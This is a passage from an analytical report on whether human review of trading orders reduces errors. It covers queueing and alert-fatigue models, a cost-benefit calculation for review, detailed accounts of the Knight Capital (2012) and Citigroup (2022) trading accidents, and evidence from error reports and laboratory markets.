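where $\rho$ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that alerts take up, $m$ is the mean review time, and $c^2$ is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. In the simple example $c^2$ is 1, so at 57 alerts an hour an alert waits 19 minutes and then takes one minute to review. Now suppose nine alerts in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes seven minutes. The mean is still one minute, but $c^2$ is 4 and the wait rises to about 48 minutes.

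Clustered alerts cause similar delays. A standard approximation replaces the 1 in the middle term with a measure of how unevenly alerts arrive, and raising that measure to 4 also lengthens the wait from 19 minutes to about 48. Alerts in a falling market are rarely independent, because one price move can push fifty orders past their limits at once. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts about computer intrusions, attributes the most serious failures to surges rather than to the usual alert rate. A trading firm that hires only enough reviewers for an average day could have the same problem.

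Sharing an approver lengthens the wait for the same reason. A desk that sends 19 requests an hour to its own approver gets an answer in about a minute and a half. If three such desks share the approver, requests arrive at 57 an hour and an answer takes 20 minutes. A second approver working from the same queue would cut this to about 1.3 minutes, if either can decide alone.

The firm can also send fewer cases to reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models a system that allows a higher error rate in its automatic decisions when reviewers are overloaded, so that it refers fewer cases to them. In trading, this would mean loosening soft blocks during a surge and letting through some wrong orders that a reviewer would have caught on a quieter day.

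### Overloaded reviewers check less

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by closing alerts without investigating them. FINRA (2025) found that Velocity Clearing, an American broker, had closed more than 147,000 alerts about possible market manipulation this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, this was 98% of the alerts in question, and staff sometimes closed hundreds or thousands in a day. The firm's next surveillance system produced about 15.2 million alerts, of which 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025. Reviewing all 15.2 million at one minute each would take one full-time reviewer more than 120 years.

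Velocity accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA also criticised the firm's lack of guidance and training, so volume wasn't the only cause. The alerts concerned past trades, but traders can also skip over pre-trade warnings. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode a list of them without reading them all.

Reviewers have a reason to hurry because most alerts are false. In the earlier example of a soft block that flags 1% of sound orders, about 8% of alerts concern wrong orders. If the block flags 5% of sound orders in a volatile market, that share drops below 2%. The share of real alerts can be much lower in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

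Most of the research on how false alarms affect people comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, including staff ignoring or switching off alarms. Fourteen studies found positive effects.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care in three and a half years. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits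 made no detectable difference.

This study was observational, and a clinician may be right to reject a reminder. But if the pattern holds for traders, a firm might gain more by merging six warnings about the same order into one than by giving each trader fewer orders.

Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who is behaving quite rationally checks an item only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

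$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $K$ is the loss from a missed error and $\kappa$ is how quickly checking reduces the risk. The remaining term, $\theta$, is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Congestion raises $\theta$, so the reviewer lets more items through unchecked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% when risky items became more common. Those figures depend on parameters they chose for illustration. In trading, $K$ would also rise under stress, which would push the threshold back down.

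### What ten minutes cost

Traders judge how well they carried out an order by its implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the price they got. *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) divides this into a delay cost, a trading cost and an opportunity cost. If a trader wants to buy $X$ shares and manages to buy $x$ at an average price $\bar{p}$, the total is

$$x(P_0 - P_d) + x(\bar{p} - P_0) + (X - x)(P_N - P_d)$$

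where $P_d$ is the price at the decision, $P_0$ the price when the order goes out, and $P_N$ the price at the end of the period. A reviewer who holds the order affects the first term, and one who refuses it affects the last.

Suppose a reviewer holds a $50 million order for 10 minutes of a 390-minute trading day. If prices follow a random walk, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so for a daily volatility $v$ it is

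$$\$50{,}000{,}000 \times v \times \sqrt{\frac{10}{390}}$$

This comes to about $80,000 at a daily volatility of 1% and $400,000 at 5%. A typical move here means one standard deviation, so under a normal distribution the actual move is smaller about two-thirds of the time. Volatility of 5% is rare. SteelEye's *Market Abuse Challenges Putting Compliance Teams Under Pressure* reports that the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, passed 80 in mid-March 2020. A VIX of 80 is equivalent to about 5% a day. After the tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, the S&P 500 fell 11.5% by 8 April, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025).

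Risk grows with the square root of the delay, so the first minute adds more risk than any later one. At 5% volatility, the typical move during a one-minute hold is about $127,000. A firm that cuts its reviews from ten minutes to one therefore removes only about two-thirds of the risk.

If the price is as likely to rise as to fall during the delay, waiting helps about as often as it hurts, and the average cost is zero. But a longer wait makes the eventual price more uncertain, and the firm may dislike that added risk, for instance if a bad move would breach a loss limit. *The effect of latency on optimal order execution policy* (2025) gives this growing uncertainty as a reason traders usually prefer prompt execution.

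Delay costs money on average only if prices tend to move against the order while it waits. They tend to when other traders are acting on the same news, or when a falling market leads many funds to sell at once. A market maker with an outdated quote faces the same risk, while a pension fund that rebalances on a fixed date faces much less of it. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) likewise finds, in a mathematical model, that latency costs more when an order is more exposed to adverse selection, the tendency of an order to trade just before the price moves against it.

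Even a few milliseconds of delay are expensive for fast strategies. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) compared trading costs under delays of up to 5 milliseconds. The cost of an aggressive strategy, which trades against orders already waiting in the market, rose from 0.087 ticks (the smallest price steps) per contract with no delay to 0.296 with a 5-millisecond delay. The cost of a passive strategy, which posts orders and waits, rose from 0.097 to 0.150.

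These costs can't be extrapolated to human review. The aggressive strategy lost 0.042 ticks for each millisecond of delay, and at that rate a ten-minute review would lose about 25,000 ticks, which is implausible. More likely, the information behind such a trade loses its value very quickly, so a strategy that had to wait for a person would need some other reason to trade.

### Working out whether a review pays

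Review is worth its cost when

$$p\,h\,L > D + (1-p)\,s\,G$$

On the left, $p$ is the chance that the order is wrong, $h$ is the chance that the reviewer catches it if so, and $L$ is the loss avoided. On the right, $D$ is the expected cost of delay, $s$ is the chance that the reviewer refuses a sound order, and $G$ is the cost of refusing one.

The table applies this to the $50 million order, held for 10 minutes after a soft block flags it. The chances that the order is wrong come from the soft-block example, and the delay costs assume that prices move against the order by a tenth of the typical move on average. The other inputs are guesses, chosen so that under stress reviewers make more mistakes and each mistake costs more.

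| | Calm market (1% volatility) | Stressed market (5% volatility) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flagged order is wrong | 8% | 1.8% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong order | 90% | 60% |
| Loss avoided by catching it | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **Expected saving** | **$36,000** | **$16,200** |
| Expected cost of delay | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer refuses a sound order | 2% | 5% |
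| Cost of refusing a sound order | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected cost of refusals | $1,800 | $14,700 |
| **Net benefit of review** | **$26,200** | **–$38,500** |

Human review saves money in the calm market but loses money in the stressed one, even though a wrong order does three times as much damage under stress. This is mainly because delay costs more under stress and many more of the alerts are false. If prices did not tend to move against the order, review under stress would roughly break even. If 8% of flagged orders were wrong, as in the calm market, it would save about $18,000 on net. A firm may therefore gain more by improving the filter that flags orders than by speeding up review.

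A very large possible loss can reverse the result. If each wrong order that reaches the reviewer would cost the firm $100 million, review in the stressed market saves more than the delay costs even when only one flagged order in a thousand is wrong.

Few firms could fill in this table from their own records. They would need to log the price when a check stopped an order and when someone released it, then determine whether the order had been sound. Measured approval times are also scarce, although some exist for an AI trading agent.

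### Which trades can wait

Suppose the expected profit from a trade halves every $H$ minutes. A delay of $T$ minutes then destroys a fraction

$$1 - 2^{-T/H}$$

of that profit. If the profit halves every second, a ten-minute review leaves nothing. It destroys half the profit if $H$ is ten minutes, 11% if $H$ is an hour, and less than 0.4% if $H$ is five trading days. A slow strategy can therefore go through a careful review at little cost, even in a volatile market, unless it is selling alongside many similar funds.

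How often a person has to decide also matters. If 1% of a firm's orders need review and each waits 20 minutes, the average delay across all orders is 12 seconds. That average is misleading because 99% of orders don't wait at all. Under stress, the orders that wait are likely to be urgent, since the price move that triggers the review is often also the reason for the trade.

Rare large orders suit human review. A desk that sends three a day to an approver has practically no queue, and each order is large enough to justify a few minutes of thought. The approver can decide once on the whole order and let software split it into smaller trades and time them. If the software trades for the rest of the day, a ten-minute review at the start takes less than 3% of the time available.

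When authority is delegated in advance, such as through a pre-approved range for a price collar, the risk manager still needs time to diagnose the problem but not to get approval. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that ESMA expects firms to apply pre-trade controls even to market makers' quotes, and strongly recommends soft blocks alongside the compulsory hard ones. Quotes can't wait for a person to review them, so only the hard blocks are of much use there.

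Human review causes a material delay when a trade loses its value in minutes or less, or when so many orders need a decision that a queue forms. Market stress can make a harmless review harmful by making trades more urgent and by adding orders to the queue.

### Orders that reduce risk

Suppose one fund wants to buy $50 million of shares and another wants to sell $50 million. If a reviewer holds both orders for ten minutes at 5% volatility, a typical price move changes the value of each order by $400,000. The buyer may have to pay more, but it can still walk away without losing money. The seller still owns the shares, so it loses money if the price falls, and if it borrowed to buy them, its lender may demand more collateral.

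Mistaken purchases and sales also differ in cost. A mistaken purchase leaves the buyer with a risk it never intended to take, whereas a mistaken sale leaves the seller in cash. Reversing the sale costs the spread plus any rise in the price, which can still be expensive in a fast rebound.

This suggests that if nobody answers an alert in time, the purchase should lapse, while the sale should go ahead after a short wait. A firm could also release half the sale immediately, which would reduce the typical change in the value of the unsold half during the review to $200,000.

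The software has to identify which orders reduce risk. Exempting sales from review only up to the size of the holding is safer than exempting any order that leaves a smaller position. If the fund sold $80 million of shares from a holding of $50 million, it would have a short position of $30 million, meaning that it owed shares it didn't own. That position is smaller than the original, but a faulty algorithm might make exactly this kind of sale. The test should also count each sale as soon as it goes out, so that a duplicate can't use the same exemption.

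The test also needs to cover the firm's whole position, because a sale of index futures that protects a portfolio of shares looks like a new bet if the shares are in another account. Even a correct test shows only whether an order raises or lowers risk, not whether its price is reasonable. Selling a holding at a tenth of the market price also reduces risk, so the exemption should remove the wait for human review but keep the price collar.

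## How well did people stop faulty orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup?

People at both firms stopped the faulty orders too late to prevent heavy losses. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, traded shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The trader cancelled it about 14 minutes after the selling began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

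Knight's accident started with a software release and Citigroup's with a typing error on a British bank holiday. Neither began in a market-wide crisis, so they show how people respond to a sudden fault inside their own firm. The same staff might well have been slower in a crisis, with more alerts to deal with.

### Knight Capital: an old function on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its systems, a router, filled each customer order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to a setting that this code reused. The setting had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted.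 In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was full, and nobody retested the function. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

Knight installed the new code over several days, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work. A staged release usually limits the damage from bad code, but this one probably didn't reveal the missed server because the exchange's programme hadn't started yet.

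The first warning came at 8:01 on the morning of the accident, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by monitoring them. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the SEC's order doesn't give the number of other automatic emails the same people received. But staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the market open, so speed was not the problem at this stage.

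### The 45 minutes after the open

Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg, and the router sent millions of orders to the market. These produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Most of Knight's automatic checks examined orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were sound, and the fault arose after these checks. A price limit carried over to the router's own orders, but it exempted orders that customers had sent before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router never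 received this information.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so trading continued after Knight exceeded it.

At the open, senior staff noticed the positions on a monitoring tool that gave no automatic alerts, so somebody had to be watching it. The tool did not display the limits, which viewers had to know already. When volume was high, it also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from. The exchange noticed too, and its chief executive said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*).

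Most of the 45 minutes therefore went on diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed people briefed on the matter, reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and left it mainly to the technology team, who worked on the system while it was still trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a natural guess on the day of a new release, but it made things worse because further customer orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not give a time for this step in its order on the case, so readers cannot work out from it how much of the loss the attempted repair caused.

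It is also unclear who ended the trading. The SEC writes only that Knight stopped sending the orders. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), the exchange called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the trading had lasted even a minute or two.

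Some researchers doubt that people can reliably control systems like this. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to automated markets. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee, and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. The failed repair fits the first condition well. It fits the second less well, because staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router and didn't need to understand Power Peg to do so. In the SEC's view, they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Min and Borch think that firms can reduce the risk of such collapses by adopting the habits of organisations such as aircraft carriers, where crews report and act early on small failures,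 comparable to the 97 emails at Knight.

### How soon a limit would have stopped Knight

Adding the purchases and the short sales gives a final gross position of about $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, it grew by

$$\frac{\$6{,}650\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}} \approx \$148\text{ million a minute}$$

or about $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have reached its $2 million limit in 0.8 seconds. If Knight had tied the limit to order entry, software could have stopped the router about a second after the fault began.

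The table extends the calculation to other ways of stopping. It assumes that the account started empty, that the position grew at a constant rate, that a limit counted each trade immediately, and that the loss was about 7% of the position, whatever its size. The 17-second figure is the longest delay that European rules allow for a real-time alert plus the time needed to read it.

| What stops the router | Time after the open | Gross position | Loss |
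|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Person acts as soon as they have read an alert | 17 seconds | $42 million | $2.9 million |
| $100 million limit | 41 seconds | $100 million | $6.9 million |
| Staff disconnect it when the exchange calls | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What happened | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The growth was not really constant. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that total trading on the exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and peaked at 9:58 at about six times the usual level. If Knight's position grew in a similar pattern, it would have taken longer than 0.8 seconds to reach $2 million, but even at a tenth of its average growth rate it would have taken only about eight seconds. A small position is also easier to sell than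 a large one, so an early stop would probably have saved more than the table suggests.

Popper (2012) put Knight's loss at about $10 million a minute. This figure is an average, and most of the loss became final only when Knight sold the shares, so stopping one minute earlier would not necessarily have saved $10 million.

A $2 million limit might have been too tight in normal use, because the account held several kinds of temporary position and a busy but healthy morning could perhaps have taken it past the limit. Since the router handled at least 1% of American share trading, a false alarm would have delayed many sound customer orders. But the $100 million limit in the table would still have prevented about 98% of the loss. One of Knight's trading groups already used such controls, automatically shutting down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

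*Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight took a $143 million charge for its weaker brand and competitive position, on top of the trading loss. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for a majority stake. Knight paid a $12 million fine to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

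### Citigroup: two confirmations and a wrong number

The Citigroup trader was hedging (offsetting the risk of) a client's large trade in futures on a world share index. As part of the hedge, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct what followed almost to the second.

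Before going on, the trader checked the order's size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed 65 hard blocks with 646 soft ones, and the trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken 24 minutes, longer than the accident lasted. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom and gave no figure because market data was missing.

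The trader overrode the soft blocks and then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that asked for final confirmation. This pop-up correctly displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader didn't have to scroll to see it.

The second click is strong evidence that a person's approval can do very little to stop a faulty order, even when the screen displays the right number. Habit may have played a part. The PRA describes a November 2020 incident on the same desk in which a trader closed a warning and later explained that traders often received it because of problems with data and price limits.

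### What the blocks stopped

Software removed most of the basket in stages:

| Step | What acted | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | Trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | Order-entry software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on for execution | Trader's confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | Execution software | 7 | $7 billion |
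| Accepted by the trading algorithm | Execution software | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | Execution software | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active until cancelled | Trader | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The two British regulators give different figures for how much got past the blocks because they count at different steps. The PRA counts the $196 billion that left the order-entry software. The FCA (2024), in its public summary, counts the $189 billion that reached the algorithm, so it puts the blocked amount at $255 billion. The FCA's notice contains both the $196 billion and the $189 billion figures.

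Neither amount reached an exchange in full. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, and Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time of the cancellation. That is about $100 million a minute, not far below Knight's average. An algorithm that sold everything at once would have left the trader practically no time to correct the mistake.

The hard blocks worked as Citigroup had set them, but the settings were very loose. The limit on a single share order was $2 billion, roughly 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million.

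Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. The increase may have been sensible at the time, but Citigroup kept it long after the reason had gone and didn't review it again until after the accident, more than two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

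### Nobody connected the alerts to the falling market

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the execution software issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders, one for each order it had accepted. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on scheduled leave and had handed over, eight minutes before the pop-up, to a desk that mainly looked after external clients' orders. The FCA found that the monitoring team was understaffed and that one post had been vacant for a year.

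The covering desk did not act on the alerts, although its staff could have seen on the screen that all the orders came from one desk and one trader. They did notice that the market was falling, and they answered clients' questions about the fall, called trading desks within the firm and checked the newswires for a cause. They did not learn that Citigroup was responsible until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

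A separate risk team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. When nobody replied, the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled what remained at 09:10:30. The PRA's figure of about 15 minutes is measured from the entry of the order, slightly before the selling began.

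The worst of the market's fall was probably over by the time of the cancellation. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. According to a disciplinary decision reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, shares fell by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. The cancellation still mattered because $24.6 billion of orders were active and the algorithm would have kept selling.

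The exchange had trouble finding anyone at Citigroup who could explain the fall. The person registered as head of trading no longer held that job, and it took several calls to reach somebody in charge. The exchange learned the cause more than an hour after the selling began, and Citigroup asked it to cancel trades about three hours after that.

Citigroup agreed to pay £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The German regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's German unit almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The Nasdaq exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki added fines of SEK 6 million and €350,000 respectively.

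### Where the time went

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Technician missed a server days earlier | Trader used the wrong box about two minutes earlier |
| First automatic warning | 89 minutes before trading | Before the order left the firm |
| Person notices a problem in the firm's own trading | At or soon after the open | About 10 minutes after selling began |
| Faulty trading ends | After about 45 minutes | After about 14 minutes |
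| Who ended it | Unclear | The trader who made the error |
| Automatic control that would have acted sooner | Position limit tied to order entry | Hard block on the basket's total value |

Citigroup's systems detected the problem almost instantly, but it took ten minutes for the right person to look at the right screen. Diagnosing the problem and cancelling the orders then took three and a half minutes. Staff at Knight noticed the problem early but spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it. Better alerts would have helped Citigroup most, while Knight needed a rule allowing staff to disconnect the router before they knew what was wrong with it.

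Citigroup could have prevented its accident entirely with an automatic control that its New York desk had used since 2013, a hard block on the total value of a basket. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, about 70 times the sale the London trader intended, so it would hardly ever have interfered with a sound order of that kind. The erroneous basket was over 100 times the limit. The London desk had a different hard block, set at 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, for orders that went straight to an exchange. The FCA found that this block would have stopped every order in the basket if Citigroup had also applied it to orders sent through its algorithms.

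People would still have had to choose these limits and remember to apply them to every system. A second technician could also have prevented Knight's accident by checking the servers, which would have delayed the release slightly but not any customer's order. In both cases, human oversight would have been least disruptive before trading began.

### Accidents chosen for their size give no error rate

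Regulators investigated these accidents because they were large. If a trader notices a mistake within ten seconds and cancels the order, there is normally no public report. If people caught 990 out of 1,000 faulty orders in time, the public record would consist mostly of the other ten, and a reader could easily conclude that people never catch faulty orders. The record would also leave out the faulty orders that automatic limits stopped.

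Investigations occasionally uncover smaller incidents. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to set its prices. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether it could stop faulty orders from other systems.

The PRA describes several incidents at Citigroup, and people's role in stopping them varied. In November 2020, a trader noticed that orders were executing too slowly, worked out the reason with a colleague and kept the loss small. In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 unintended orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff first sought approval from a trading desk, and had cancelled the order by 14:45. The software had sent 1,066,493 orders by then, which would take about half an hour at that rate,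 so the fault probably ran for about 12 minutes before anyone noticed and another 18 before it was stopped. Citigroup's own monitoring staff received no warning because a software bug had switched off the check that would have triggered one.

In May 2018, Citigroup staff turned a sound trade into a faulty one by resubmitting only the buying side. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price so that a client could move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. Staff split the purchase in two and resubmitted an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, before the closing auction ended. They did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

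These incidents do not give an error rate either, because the PRA selected them as examples of weak controls. Citigroup probably couldn't have calculated one from its own records. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders in the region had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including those in the system that later displayed the 711 warnings.

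## Does human involvement reduce trading errors?

Human checks catch many slow, clerical errors, but there is little evidence on how well people catch the errors of a fast trading system. At one energy trading firm, staff and systems together caught 70% of the errors that employees reported. No public data compare the same system with and without human review, so the evidence comes from error reports, laboratory markets, the closure of a trading floor in 2020 and the returns of investment funds. Each measures something different.

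### The test that would settle the question

A trading firm could run the ideal test on its own orders. Whenever a soft block flagged an order, software would decide at random whether to send it to a reviewer or release it at once, so both groups of orders would face the same system and the same market. Assessors would later compare each order with the instructions behind it and decide whether it was wrong, without knowing which group it belonged to or what the price did next. The benefit of review per flagged order would be

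$$(W_0 - W_1) - (M_1 - M_0)$$

where $W$ is the average loss from wrong orders and $M$ is the average loss from missed or late ones. The subscript is 1 for orders that went to a reviewer and 0 for the rest.

In the earlier example of a stressed market, 1.8% of flagged orders were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, so review would cut the share of flagged orders that were wrong and reached the market from 1.8% to about 0.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 1,700 flagged orders in each group. If the firm flagged 500 orders a day, that would take about a week of stressed trading, and longer in practice because orders flagged on the same day often go wrong for the same reason. Measuring the money saved would take longer still, since one huge wrong order can lose more than thousands of small ones.

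Few firms would deliberately release orders that their own controls had flagged. A safer test would vary the amount of review, for example by sending some orders to one reviewer and others to two.

A test in a calm market would not be enough to show whether human involvement reduces errors under stress. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, warns that the results of trials of such tools can depend on how people respond to them, and that this response may change if false alarms become more common. False alarms do become more common in a stressed market.

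*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) is the published test with the most similar design, although it involves no human reviewer. For each position, it compares a language-model agent's own decision about when to exit with a fixed rule that closed the position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the result by 39 basis points per position, with a confidence interval of 21 to 57. About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations, in which positions are forcibly closed. Eleven of the 16 exit rules tested gave a clear improvement, but none made a profit.

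The comparison is paired, so differences in the market or in the choice of trade can't explain the result. A test of human review would also need to be paired. It would need an outcome measure other than return, because a better return doesn't show that the agents' own exits were errors.

### What staff catch at an ordinary trading firm

The best public estimate of a trading error rate comes from *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016), which collected two years of incident reports from staff at a large energy trading company. The study counted any avoidable event that lost money or could have, including mistyped prices, misunderstood instructions and trades recorded late. Staff reported about 750 incidents, equal to 1.08% of the firm's transactions.

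In 70% of these incidents, the firm detected and fixed the error in time. In the other 30%, about 225 incidents in two years, the error got past every layer of checks. An error on the trading desk could pass through the middle office and reach the back office, whose cross-check was the last chance to find it.

This 70% could be too high or too low. Reporting was voluntary, so errors that nobody noticed are missing, which makes the firm's checks look better than they were. But staff may not have reported small mistakes that they fixed immediately, which would make the checks look worse. The figure also combines the work of people and software.

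In a later study, *Near misses in financial trading*, Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018) analysed 1,000 errors that a trading organisation had caught in time. Slips and memory lapses contributed to 52% of them, and problems with the computer interface to 21%. Teamwork helped to prevent harm in 65% of cases, and situation awareness (noticing and understanding what was going on) helped in 46%. However, the sample includes only errors that were caught in time, and staff may have worked together just as well when errors were missed.

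The energy firm booked about 37,500 transactions a year, or roughly 150 per working day. An algorithm sending 50 orders a second would reach 150 in three seconds. A back office can correct a badly recorded deal before it settles, but it cannot make corrections at that pace. The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a firm can catch errors in large, infrequent trades, but not to how well someone can supervise a fast algorithm.

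### A laboratory market with a stop button

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, in *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), tested what happens when people have trading robots and can choose whether to use them. They recruited 137 participants, mostly in groups of eight, for 17 sessions at two Australian universities. Each group traded a single share for 15 periods. At the end of every period the share paid a random dividend that averaged 50 cents in the experiment's currency, and after the last dividend it was worthless. Its fundamental value in period $p$ was therefore

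$$0.50 \times (16 - p)$$

or $7.50 at the start and $0.50 in the last period. Participants knew this, but in markets of this kind prices usually rise far above the fundamental value and then collapse.

The robots followed simple instructions, such as buying any share offered below a price the participant had chosen. In some sessions, participants could stop a robot at any time. In others, the robot ran until the end of the period. In a third group, robots also ran until the end, and participants paid a penalty if they didn't start one. All participants could trade by hand throughout. Comparing the sessions with and without a stop button is a fairly close test of the value of human intervention.

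| Type of session | Number of sessions | Average gap between price and fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand only | 4 | $1.79 |
| Optional robots with a stop button | 7 | $1.72 |
| Optional robots without a stop button | 3 | $2.09 |
| Compulsory robots without a stop button | 3 | $1.61 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Prices formed the usual bubble in every type of session, and the stop button had no detectable effect on mispricing. But each group without the button had only three sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

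Sudden price jumps were more frequent with robots, especially in the first period, but after allowing for differences between periods, Asparouhova and colleagues found a significant increase only where robots were compulsory. The stop button may also have done some harm while people were learning. In one session, participants launched 35 robots in the first period, but only about five were running at any moment because people kept stopping them and starting others. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the volatile prices in that period to this switching.

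Trades that included a manual order had about 65% lower odds of being part of a flash crash. Manual orders as a whole were not associated with sudden price rises, but small manual orders that triggered a trade were associated with roughly double the odds of a sudden rise.

Participants who used robots did not earn more on average. In a regression that included both measures, earnings rose with the number of robots a participant launched but fell with the share of their orders that robots sent. The people who did best therefore combined robots with manual trading. The regression explains only about 9% of the variation in earnings. Participants also chose how to trade, and Asparouhova and colleagues point out that people with the skill to use robots well may also have been better at trading by hand.

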